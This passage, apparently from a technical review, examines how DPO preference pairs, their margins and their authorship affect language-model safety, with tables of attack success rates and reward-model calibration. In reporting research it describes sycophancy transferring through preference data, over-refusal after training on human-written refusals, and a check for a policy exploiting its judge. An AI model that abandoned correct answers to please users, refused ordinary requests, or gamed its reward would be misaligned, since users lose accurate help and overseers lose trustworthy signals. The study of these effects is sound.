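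At a margin of 4.6, learning from a pair nearly stops. *PairIT* (2026), a paper on designing molecules, derives a general bound on the size of a pair's gradient:

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\rVert \le 2M\beta\,e^{-m}$$

M caps the gradient of either completion's log-probability. The bound shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, and at a margin of 4.6 it is a hundredth of its value at zero. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that if the reference model strongly favors the wrong completion, the gradient can fade too early, while the trained model still favors that completion.

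The weights may keep changing, however, because Wang and colleagues trained with RMSprop, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so partly compensates for a general decline in gradient size. But RMSprop doesn't change the pairs' relative influence, so a pair with a margin of 4.6 still has only about a fiftieth of the influence of a pair with a margin of zero.

### How a shortcut can use up the margin

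Saturation matters because a shortcut can widen the margin before the model has learned much about safety. In a simplified example, two features distinguish the completions in every pair. The preferred one refuses and sounds like GPT-4o, while the rejected one complies and sounds like the model itself. Suppose the difference in style is three times as large in the model's internal features as the difference between refusing and complying. If the margin is a weighted sum of the two differences and both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises the weight on style three times as fast. Style then contributes nine times as much to the margin as refusal, because both its weight and its difference are three times as large. The trained model would have these margins:

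| First completion | Second completion | Margin of first over second |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, GPT-4o's style | Compliance, own style | 4.60 |
| Refusal, own style | Compliance, own style | 0.46 |
| Refusal, GPT-4o's style | Refusal, own style | 4.14 |
| Compliance, GPT-4o's style | Refusal, own style | 3.68 |

The model looks almost perfectly safe on the training pairs. But when a user makes a harmful request, the model can refuse or comply in either style, and the margin for refusing is only 0.46 when both answers share a style. If the training pairs had not differed in style, training would have continued until the refusal feature alone produced the full margin of 4.6. In the last row, the model favors a harmful answer in GPT-4o's style over a refusal in its own style.

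The factor of three is arbitrary, and real models aren't linear in this way. Still, the example suggests a practical test, which is to compute margins on pairs where the same author wrote both completions. Wang and colleagues don't report such margins, so they infer the shortcut from fast convergence and poor safety.

### The linear-classifier test

As further evidence, they trained a linear classifier to tell preferred from rejected completions in the data. When one completion in each pair came from GPT-4o, the classifier scored nearly all preferred completions close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0. With self-generated pairs, the two groups' scores overlapped.

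Wang and colleagues then plotted the classifier's loss on each dataset against the ASR of the model trained on it. Models trained on datasets that the classifier separated almost perfectly had high ASRs. The lowest ASRs came from moderately separable datasets rather than the least separable ones. The researchers suggest that when a classifier can hardly tell the completions apart, the completions may differ too little in safety, or the labels may contradict one another. At moderate separability, they suggest, the difference is clear enough to learn from but too subtle for surface features to capture.

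This account is plausible, but separability is a property of the data before training, whereas a margin is a property of the trained model. A model trained only briefly could have narrow margins even on perfectly separable data. Separability also doesn't show whether the distinguishing feature is a bad one. Refusals and harmful answers by the same author would also be easy to separate, because refusals share so many phrases, but the classifier would then be detecting the difference that the developer wants the model to learn. The paper doesn't state which text features the classifier used, so it is hard to judge what it detected.

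### Looking for the shortcut

To identify the shortcut, Wang and colleagues removed three candidates in turn, using the pairs that contrast human-preferred answers with the model's own. The model was apparently Llama-2-7B, whose attack success rate on these pairs matches the baseline.

| Change to the pairs | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Average lengths matched | 49% |
| Stray speaker labels, list symbols and similar debris removed | 60% |
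| Only pairs whose completions had equal relevance scores | 53% |

None of the changes helped much. With 100 requests per test, chance could explain all of the differences, including the apparent harm from cleaning up the format. The controls rule out a large effect from any one of these features alone, but they don't identify the shortcut.

One reason may be that a model's style involves far more than length and format. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognize which of four open chat models had written a text. It was right 96.3% of the time, and still 93.0% when the models had to keep their answers short and 91.4% when they had to avoid formatting. Shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy, and it reached about 50% from the first token alone. Texts by one model under different sampling settings were much harder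 to tell apart, with at most 59% accuracy when guessing would give 50%. These were responses to ordinary requests, so the figures for refusals could differ. If they are similar, authorship would be an easy shortcut for separating mixed pairs but almost useless for self-generated ones.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove that more data doesn't remove such a shortcut. Suppose one model writes all the preferred completions and another all the rejected ones, independently of each other. If a stylistic feature appears in a share p₁ of the first model's answers and p₂ of the second's, the accuracy with which that feature alone predicts the label is

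$$\frac12 + \frac12\,\lvert p_1 - p_2\rvert$$

If the preferred author uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the other author in 30%, bullet points alone predict the label 80% of the time, regardless of the number of pairs. If many models contribute to both sides and answers are selected only for quality, differences in style tend to average out, unless better models share a style.

Their experiments, unlike those of Wang and colleagues, also measure the margin directly. They trained several small models on general tasks, using either the original pairs or pairs from only two models. The original pairs came from many models and a judge, while the two-model pairs always counted the larger model's answer as better. The two-model pairs gave wider margins and about 27% higher ranking accuracy on the training pairs, but worse benchmark results. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, the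 original pairs raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while the two-model pairs lowered it by 0.14 on average. On answers to math problems from one two-model dataset, a classifier using only 11 formatting features perfectly separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

To check the explanation, Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models, again without a judge. This improved the average score for three of the four models they trained, though not to the level reached with judged pairs. Their theory predicts this modest benefit, but the experiments didn't test safety.

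Curci and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on Wang and colleagues' view that the damage is specific to safety. Wang's team found that the data source had almost no effect on five general benchmarks, but these mostly test whether a model picks the right option, so they may have missed damage to other abilities. Curci and colleagues included tests of math, code and instruction following, for which a model has to write an answer.

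### What a model learns from the difference between two authors

If authorship is the shortcut, what does it teach the model to do? Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out that when author C wrote every preferred completion and author R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

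$$\log\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}$$

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each author would write y. Maximizing this reward makes a model more like C and less like R in every respect, including behavior that appears nowhere in the pairs.

They demonstrate this with sycophancy, measured as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The training data contained no examples of this behavior. When a large, sycophantic Qwen model wrote the preferred completions and a small one wrote the rejected ones, the trained model gave in 35% of the time, up from 12% before DPO. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 pairs flagged by an attribution method did not reduce sycophancy, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. This may also explain why removing one feature at a time didn't help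 Wang's team.

However, this result also makes the high ASRs harder to explain by authorship alone. GPT-4o probably refuses harmful requests more often than a 7-billion-parameter model with brief safety training, so learning to be more like GPT-4o should have made the models safer. One possible explanation is that many of the models' own answers were also refusals. Training on pairs of refusals would teach a model to avoid its own way of refusing without teaching it to refuse reliably in GPT-4o's way, much as happened when Razin and colleagues trained on such pairs. Nobody has checked how many of Wang and colleagues' pairs consisted of two refusals.

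### Other explanations for the high attack success rates

The datasets in this study differ in how they were labeled as well as in who wrote the answers. When GPT-4o's answer is preferred automatically, nothing ensures that it is safer than the model's own answer to the same request. For the self-generated pairs, a reward model chose the best and worst of several answers. It also labeled the pairs drawn from all 11 models. Training on those pairs led to an average ASR of 22.2%, much closer to the 14.3% for self-generated pairs than to the 53.8% for GPT-4o's answers. Better labeling could account for much of the improvement, but so could the mixture of authors, since drawing from a pool makes authorship a weaker clue to which answer is preferred. Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's answers and the model's own. Results for that variant would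 help separate these explanations, but they don't include it in their table of safety results.

Labels are an even bigger problem for the human-preferred answers. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026), which also trains on PKU-SafeRLHF, counts 32,656 pairs with two unsafe answers among 73,907, and Kumar and colleagues' check with GPT-4o-mini found a still higher share of unsafe preferred answers. The human annotators compared the two original answers, but that comparison no longer applies once the model's own answer replaces the rejected one, so a pair may teach the model to prefer a harmful answer to a safe one. This could explain why the ASR rose from 25.7% to 56.5% although the preferred answers came from the same source. The three control experiments used these same pairs, and adjusting length or format could not have corrected reversed labels.

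Wang and colleagues also give no ASR for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made them less safe or merely failed to make them safer. They call AdvBench a jailbreaking test set, but its requests are plain harmful instructions, and they describe no attack that altered them. The high rates therefore seem to show failures on undisguised requests. This is arguably a more basic problem than weakness to jailbreaks, but the rates don't directly measure that weakness.

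Self-generated pairs worked for Wang and colleagues, but Razin and colleagues' models refused far less after training on their own answers. This may be because most of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues started from models with only brief safety training and picked the extremes of several answers, so their pairs probably differed in safety more often.

### Distinct in safety or distinct in authorship

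Much practical advice favors clearly distinct pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, calls high contrast between the two completions critical for improvement through DPO. Its developers found that the pairs no longer differed enough to be useful when all the answers came from strong models. *G-Zero* (2026), a method in which a model generates its own training data, instead keeps pairs with a smaller gap, because a very large gap makes the preference trivial to satisfy.

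The two recommendations are compatible if contrast in quality helps and contrast in irrelevant features hurts. About half of Olmo 3's pairs came from the same large and small Qwen models that Blank and colleagues studied, so the answers in those pairs differed in both ways. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) found that the DPO stage increased the share of unsafe answers in both main versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, but its comparison can't show whether pairing answers from different models caused the increase.

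A developer can have the model write both completions in a safety pair, so that they differ in safety but not in authorship. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one way to do this. For each safety prompt, the developers sampled four answers from the model and had a judge score their safety from 1 to 5. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest if the best scored above 3 and the two differed by at least one point. They also dropped pairs if one completion was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. A wide margin on such pairs is much more likely to reflect safety, although a one-point gap can still be a small difference in safety.

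A model that hardly ever refuses will not produce safe answers this way. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, got around this by instructing their 1.9-billion-parameter model to refuse and using its refusal as the preferred completion. They had also tried refusals written by people, to which the model assigned very low probability. Training on those made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. They give no figures, but their comparison changes only who wrote the refusal, unlike Wang and colleagues' experiments. It also suggests that a mismatch in authorship doesn't always raise the ASR. When every preferred completion is a refusal, the mismatch may instead make the model refuse too often.

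Having the same model write both completions is neither necessary nor sufficient for safe behavior. Razin and colleagues' gold pairs came from various models, yet training on them didn't reduce refusals. In the failed Brazilian-Portuguese run, the model had written both completions, and training still didn't make it refuse. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that later training the next version on about 28,400 pairs from outside sources didn't make it safer either.

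## Whether margins that grow during training track better behavior

Comparing finished models doesn't show whether the margin is useful within a single training run. Training tools plot the average implicit margin at each step, and a rising curve naturally looks like progress. Some researchers also use margin growth to choose their final model. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, selects the checkpoint with the most validation pairs whose length-normalized margin has widened relative to the reference model.

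However, the curve rises almost regardless of how the model behaves, because a wider margin always lowers the DPO loss. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives from this that training pushes margins toward infinity, so a model can become more confident without knowing any more facts. The shape of the curve is predictable too. If the model trains on a single pair and the gradient of the log-probability margin keeps a constant size, the implicit margin m follows

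$$m + e^m = 1 + kt$$

where t is training time and k a constant. With k = 1, the margin takes 2.7 units of time to reach 1, 8.4 to reach 2 and 152 to reach 5. The curve therefore climbs steeply and then flattens, whether or not the model's answers are still changing.

### Wider gaps and worse answers

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether answers improve as the margin grows during training. They trained Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, a hinge loss and identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for a fixed change in the log-probability margin instead of an ever larger one. For each loss, they tried six values of its main parameter. They tracked the length-normalized margin on validation pairs and had the models answer 433 prompts on tasks such as coding and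 reasoning. A reward model scored these answers against those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other models, and the sigmoid of the score difference gave a win probability.

The settings with the largest margins did not give the best answers. After about 1,000 steps, very large margins could coincide with a falling win probability, especially under DPO and IPO. On UltraFeedback, the public dataset in this experiment, 1,000 steps are about half of one pass through the data, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain the decline. The best checkpoints usually assigned moderate log-probabilities to both completions, rather than the highest to the preferred one and the lowest to the other.

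Shi and colleagues also plotted win probability against the log-probability of the preferred completions alone. A quadratic curve fitted these points with 24% less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger one. A quadratic always fits its own data at least as well as a line, but this improvement is large enough to suggest a real bend. They call the pattern likelihood over-optimization, meaning that past some point, making the preferred completions more probable makes the model's answers worse.

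Their explanation is that a slightly lower likelihood leaves room for more varied answers, which helps on unfamiliar prompts. Factual recall, however, improved steadily with likelihood, so the best stopping point depends on the task. Win probability, the outcome measure, is itself calculated from an explicit reward margin, so an error in the reward model would affect every result.

### Two warning signs

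Shi and colleagues propose two signals that more variety has started to do harm. One is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens. Entropy is high when the probabilities are nearly equal and low when one token dominates. The following example uses four tokens instead of ten:

| Stage of training | Token from the preferred completion | Three other tokens | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
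| Start | 0.70 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.36 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.92 |
| Late | 0.05 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 |

As the preferred token loses probability, the alternatives first become nearly as likely, and entropy rises. Later, one alternative becomes much more likely than the other tokens, and entropy falls. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often peaked at the same time as win probability.

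The other signal is a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. It appeared with the hinge loss, under which entropy kept rising. If the top ten hold 80% of the probability instead of 99%, plain sampling draws about 20 of every 100 tokens from outside them instead of 1. Such text can drift into another language partway through.

Neither signal needs a judge, so both are easy to monitor. For refusals, though, falling entropy is ambiguous. A model that begins a refusal half the time and a harmful answer the other half has an entropy of 1 bit on that choice. If training raises refusals to 99%, entropy drops to 0.08 bits, and the model has become safer. Entropy is probably more useful on ordinary requests, where it could reveal damage to other abilities.

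### Why DPO seldom corrects a wrong ranking

The average margin can also grow while few pairs change order. Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, or how often a model gives the preferred completion a higher probability than the rejected one. It was below 60% on common datasets for most of the preference-tuned models they tested. On one of these datasets, four models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% with length-normalized log-probabilities. The unnormalized figures are lower partly because preferred completions tend to be longer in general chat data.

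The DPO objective itself permits far better rankings. If a share α of raters prefer the first completion of a pair, perfect optimization would multiply the reference model's odds in its favor by

$$\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, this factor is about a million. Chen and colleagues calculated that the same four models, if trained perfectly, would typically rank at least 93% of pairs correctly by full log-probability.

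Real training stops long before that. Suppose the reference model gives the wrong completion a log-probability c higher than the right one. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the implicit margin reaches βc, which is equivalent to a DPO loss of at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 10, the loss has to fall from its initial 0.69 to 0.31. With c = 40, it has to fall to 0.018, by which point the pair's weight in training is below 2%.

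To see how often rankings change in practice, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At the step with the lowest validation loss, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it had originally misranked. Margins kept growing on nearly all the other pairs, including many already in the right order. A rise in the average margin that comes from this growth is weak evidence of progress on the requests where the model still needs to improve.

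### Distance from the reference model

Higher ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee better answers either. Chen and colleagues compared it with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a competitor's. The two rose together early in DPO training, but as the weights moved further from the reference model, win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test pairs was still improving as win rate fell, so the usual check for overfitting would have missed the problem. When they scaled the reference model's term in the loss by factors from 0 to 2, ranking accuracy and win rate agreed better when the term had more influence. They suspect that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability the model acquired before preference training.

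Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those written by people. Win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. This divergence measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. With d as its square root, the results followed

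$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and declines after that. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support a hump but not this exact formula.

Runs with looser limits on divergence often reached their best win rate after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was less prone to deterioration than DPO. IPO's fixed target margin may be part of the reason, but a fixed target doesn't help if it is too large. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), larger target margins made over-optimization worse for a 1-billion-parameter model trained with SimPO.

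Rafailov and colleagues also checked the statistics developers normally watch. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO the correlation was weak and positive, but it came entirely from differences in model size, because larger models fitted the pairs better and also wrote better summaries. Among IPO runs of the same size, accuracy did not predict win rate. Loss was no better as a predictor. A correlation between models may therefore be a poor guide for choosing among checkpoints.

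### Fixed pairs and the model's own answers

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that this mismatch is to be expected. They require a measure to respect preferences, and also to weight each answer by how often the model gives it. They prove that only win rate, or a version that first transforms each preference probability with an increasing function, meets both requirements. In its basic form it is

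$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big]$$

where the model π writes y and a competitor π₀ writes y₀. Accuracy on fixed pairs breaks the weighting requirement. Two completions that the model would produce once in a billion attempts count as much as two that it writes every day. The DPO loss has the same defect, so it can improve on the fixed pairs while the model gives more probability to bad answers outside them. Using pairs that the model wrote before training doesn't solve this, because training changes what it writes.

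The ASR weights answers in this way because a judge scores what the model generates, so Zhang and Ranganath's argument about general preferences also applies to safety. Some training curves can still be useful. Across their 72 runs of RLHF and related methods, which optimize estimated preferences on the model's own answers, a better training loss tended to go with a higher win rate. For DPO and similar methods, they recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

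A less demanding alternative is to track only the preferred completion. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO settings for agents that operate software tools. A positive implicit reward on the preferred completion, which means that the completion was more probable under the trained model than under the reference model, identified good checkpoints better than margin or accuracy did. But this rule would have failed in two of the safety experiments described earlier, the failed Brazilian-Portuguese run and Razin and colleagues' training on filtered pairs.

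### What safety runs show

Most of this evidence concerns the quality of summaries and chat answers. Cohere's second training set included some safety data, but the outcome measure did not cover refusals. Over-optimization may well look different in safety training. Refusals are short and similar across requests, so a model whose writing has deteriorated can still produce them. Many judges will also count garbled text as harmless. The ASR could therefore stay low after the model has become much less useful, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' runs with very large target margins.

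Kumar and colleagues saw mild over-optimization in the staged training of Yi-1.5-9B. The fifth pass in each stage slightly reduced quality, so they cut the number of passes to four. They are also among the few to plot the log-probability margin on held-out safety pairs throughout training. Under the staged method, the margin jumps whenever a new stage begins. This is probably partly mechanical, because updating the reference model resets every implicit margin to zero and returns every pair to its full weight of 50%. Such a jump reflects the training schedule and is not evidence of a sudden gain in safety.

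The final staged models gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, compared with 23.5% for ordinary DPO. But Kumar and colleagues measured behavior only at the end of training, so their curves can't show whether safety kept improving as the margin grew or leveled off halfway.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* comes closer to a comparison within one setup, because its failed DPO attempt had two rounds. The first lasted 24 steps, ended with an implicit margin of 0.006 and an accuracy of 56% on the training pairs, and had no effect on safety. The second used twice the learning rate for 153 steps and produced the margin of 1.03, but the model still refused none of the 16 held-out requests. Sixteen requests are too few to rule out a true refusal rate of up to about 17%, but the observed behavior did not change along with the training statistics.

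Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that a margin of 1.03 at β = 0.1 corrects the ranking only if the reference model assigned the harmful answer less than about 30,000 times the probability of the refusal. The trained model had probably moved too little from the reference model, the opposite of over-optimization. A developer can't tell from the rising margin curve which of the two has happened.

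The effect of the same training can also vary greatly between models. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained three models on PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, averaged over three sets of requests and two safety classifiers.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO on fixed pairs | DPO on newly sampled answers |
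|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28.0% | 25.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 25.0% | 25.7% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 10.8% | 4.8% |

DPO on fixed pairs more than halved the rate for Qwen compared with supervised fine-tuning, but barely changed it for the two Llama models. Sampling new answers in every pass lowered the rate for all three, which is consistent with training working best on what the model currently writes. But this method also used a separately trained reward model and more than 300 times as much computation as ordinary DPO, so the new answers may not explain all of the improvement.

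Reports of both the margin and the ASR at successive checkpoints of a safety run seem to be very rare, although the experiment would be easy. A developer could save ten checkpoints, have each answer the same few hundred harmful requests and a similar number of harmless ones, and compare the results with the margins. With 200 harmful requests and an ASR near 20%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±5.5 percentage points, so the test would reveal a large reversal late in training but not small differences between neighboring checkpoints.

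## Whether the size of a reward model's margin can be trusted

Shi and colleagues judged their checkpoints by converting a reward model's margins into win probabilities with the sigmoid function, which treats a margin of 2 as an 88% chance that the first answer is better. The reward model is well calibrated only if people prefer the first answer in about 88% of such pairs. A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still give win probabilities that are too extreme, so a wide margin may be weaker evidence of safety than a developer assumes.

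Training should in principle produce calibrated margins, because if a share p of raters prefers one answer, the expected loss is lowest when the margin m satisfies σ(m) = p. But a large model can memorize its training pairs, and the loss on a memorized pair keeps falling as its margin grows. The pairs the model scores later may also differ from the training pairs.

### How to measure calibration

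Researchers group held-out pairs by the confidence that their margins imply, then count how often the higher-scored answer really was the preferred one. In this invented example, a reward model has scored 1,000 pairs:

| Margin | Pairs | Implied agreement | Observed agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| 1 | 300 | 73% | 68% | 5 points |
| 2 | 200 | 88% | 78% | 10 points |
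| 4 | 100 | 98% | 83% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{observed}_b - \text{implied}_b \rvert = 0.4 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 15 = 5.8 \text{ points}$$

The 5.8-point error understates the problem at the widest margins, where the model's accuracy differs most from what the margins predict. Among the 100 pairs with a margin of 4, the model gets 17 wrong instead of the expected 2. A developer who skips further checks when the margin is wide relies entirely on the model's accuracy on these pairs.

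The ECE also doesn't measure how informative the margins are. The model in the example agrees with raters on 68.3% of all pairs. If it gave every pair a margin of 0.77, which implies 68.3%, its ECE would be zero, but the margins would no longer separate clear pairs from doubtful ones. The Brier score measures both calibration and informativeness. It is the average squared difference between the implied probability and the outcome (1 if raters agree with the model, 0 if they don't), so lower is better. The example scores 0.215 and the constant margin 0.217. If the example's confidences were corrected to match the observed rates, it would score 0.210, so overconfidence cancels most of the improvement its margins could give over the constant margin.

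A developer can often correct overconfidence afterwards with Platt scaling, which replaces σ(m) with σ(am + b) and fits a and b to labeled pairs. This changes the confidence attached to each margin but keeps the margins in the same order if a is positive.

### Where wider margins do mean fewer errors

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 chatbot replies from real conversations, using each user's next message to judge how satisfied the user was. The model scores replies from 1 to 4. On the normal difficulty level of RM-Bench, a public set of answer pairs, it ranked about 78% of pairs correctly. It ranked 87% correctly in the half of the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2, so its accuracy on the other half must have been around 70%. Accuracy kept rising with this threshold. The model's calibration error was 2.8%, against 8.8% for ArmoRM, a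 reward model trained on preference data.

This is good evidence that the order of the margins carries information, but weaker evidence about their size, because the 2.8% applies only after Platt scaling. Without scaling, the sigmoid would convert a margin of 0.2 to just 55% confidence. Peng and colleagues fitted a and b on half of the benchmark and tested them on the other half, so they tested on the same kind of pairs they used for fitting. The same values of a and b could be badly wrong for requests in another language or for jailbreaks.

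In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested one such change, the drift in a model's answers during training. They used a judge built by their company, FuturixAI, which takes a math problem and an answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. They fitted the judge's confidence to 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, froze the judge, and used its output as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over the 25,600 answers the model wrote during training, the judge's calibration error was 7.4 points. A second judge with the same underlying model, which took its confidence from next-token probabilities, had an error of 14.1 points. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout training, so there was no sign that the model had learned to exploit the judge.

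Calibration got worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original model mostly failed. The judge's average confidence was 28%, but only 17% of answers were correct. It still gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time, so its ranking held up better than its calibration. By analogy, a reward model calibrated on ordinary harmful requests might be overconfident on the attacks that usually succeed. The analogy is loose because refusals, unlike math answers, can't be checked against an answer key.

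The same paper reports a much worse result for an ordinary reward model. Its raw scores, passed through the sigmoid, implied that 90% of answers were correct, but only 47% were. This test is unfair to a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, because only the differences between its scores are meaningful, so a fair test of its calibration would use margins. Better calibration brought little measurable benefit in training. The final model solved 76.8% of test problems with the calibrated judge and 75.5% with the other one, a difference that could be chance.

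### The same margin on different prompts

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, call reward models miscalibrated in a different sense. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10 prompts from a helpfulness dataset and compared each answer's score with its rank among the 100. On most prompts the scores didn't rise evenly with rank, and the size of the deviation varied across prompts.

If scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1 on one prompt and from −10 to 10 on another, a margin of 2 covers the whole ranking on the first prompt but only a tenth of it on the second. If a developer averages margins over both prompts, the average mostly reflects the second.

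This doesn't prove that the implied probabilities are wrong. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, a well-calibrated reward model should give them narrow margins. But Balashankar and colleagues got better results by discarding the size of the margin. They replaced each answer's score with the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that it outscores. Rescaling the scores doesn't change this share as long as their order is preserved. In reinforcement learning on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, this reward gave higher win rates, as judged by a larger reward model, than the raw scores did at the same distance from the reference model. They estimated the share from 100 sampled answers per prompt, enough to guarantee an error below about 14 percentage points with 95% probability.

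### Near-certain preferences between equal answers

A stricter test uses pairs for which the right confidence is known to be about 50%. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) built such pairs by sampling 32 machine translations of each Chinese sentence and scoring them with an automatic quality metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and measured its implicit margins on new pairs of both kinds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these margins for β = 0.1.

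| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Tie-aware loss on clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

With ordinary training on clear pairs, the model gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. A margin of 13 implies odds of more than 400,000 to 1. The average margin on ties was still 0.7, close to the correct value of 0, because large positive and large negative margins canceled.

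The model had never seen a tie in training, and this is common, since developers often throw away pairs without a clear winner. Just adding ties to ordinary DPO calmed the margins but made the translations worse. The tie-aware loss avoided that cost. It uses a 1967 extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Rao and Kupper, in which

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{second wins}) = \sigma(-m - \alpha)$$

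and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues set α to log 3, so a margin of 0 means a 50% chance of a tie. A margin of 2 then implies a 71% chance that the first answer wins, 25% for a tie and 4% that the second wins, instead of 88% and 12%.

Two refusals in different words are equally safe. If a reward model gives such pairs margins of 10 in either direction, a margin of 10 between a refusal and a harmful answer is weak evidence that the model can tell them apart on safety. A developer could measure the spread of margins on pairs of equally safe answers and compare the safe-unsafe margins with it. The only human labeling needed is a check that both answers in each pair are refusals.

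### Choosing data by explicit or implicit margin

Another problem with implicit margins is that they often disagree with explicit ones. To measure the consequences, *Less is More* used each kind of margin to select 2,000 pairs, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each set with DPO, and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with reference answers. The explicit margins came from a reward model that scored highest in its size class on the RewardBench benchmark. The implicit margins came from a Llama model trained on 2,000 random pairs. The table gives win rates in percent.

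| Pairs used for training | Reddit summaries | Helpful and harmless dialogue | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest explicit margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Both combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| All pairs | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Each kind of margin did worse than random selection on one of the three datasets. The explicit margin did so on the dialogue data, the only set that includes harmlessness judgments, even though the reward model ranked high on a benchmark. The paper attributes this to the dialogue data being unlike the reward model's training data.

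The combined rule first converts each margin to a probability by placing it on a straight line between a lower and an upper cutoff. It then merges the probabilities p₁ and p₂:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Combining probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 gives 0.93, while combining 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5, because equally strong opposing judgments cancel out. The straight line only roughly approximates calibration, and the formula assumes that the two sources make independent errors. Still, the combined rule was best or close to best on all three datasets, which suggests that agreement between two different margins is better evidence than the size of either one. Margins from two similar models would add much less, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

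### Alignment potential

Huang and colleagues subtract one kind of margin from the other. In theory, a perfectly trained DPO model has implicit margins equal to the explicit ones, so the difference shows how much the model still has to learn from a pair. They call it alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = \lvert r(x,y_s) - r(x,y_u)\rvert - \lvert \hat r(x,y_s) - \hat r(x,y_u)\rvert$$

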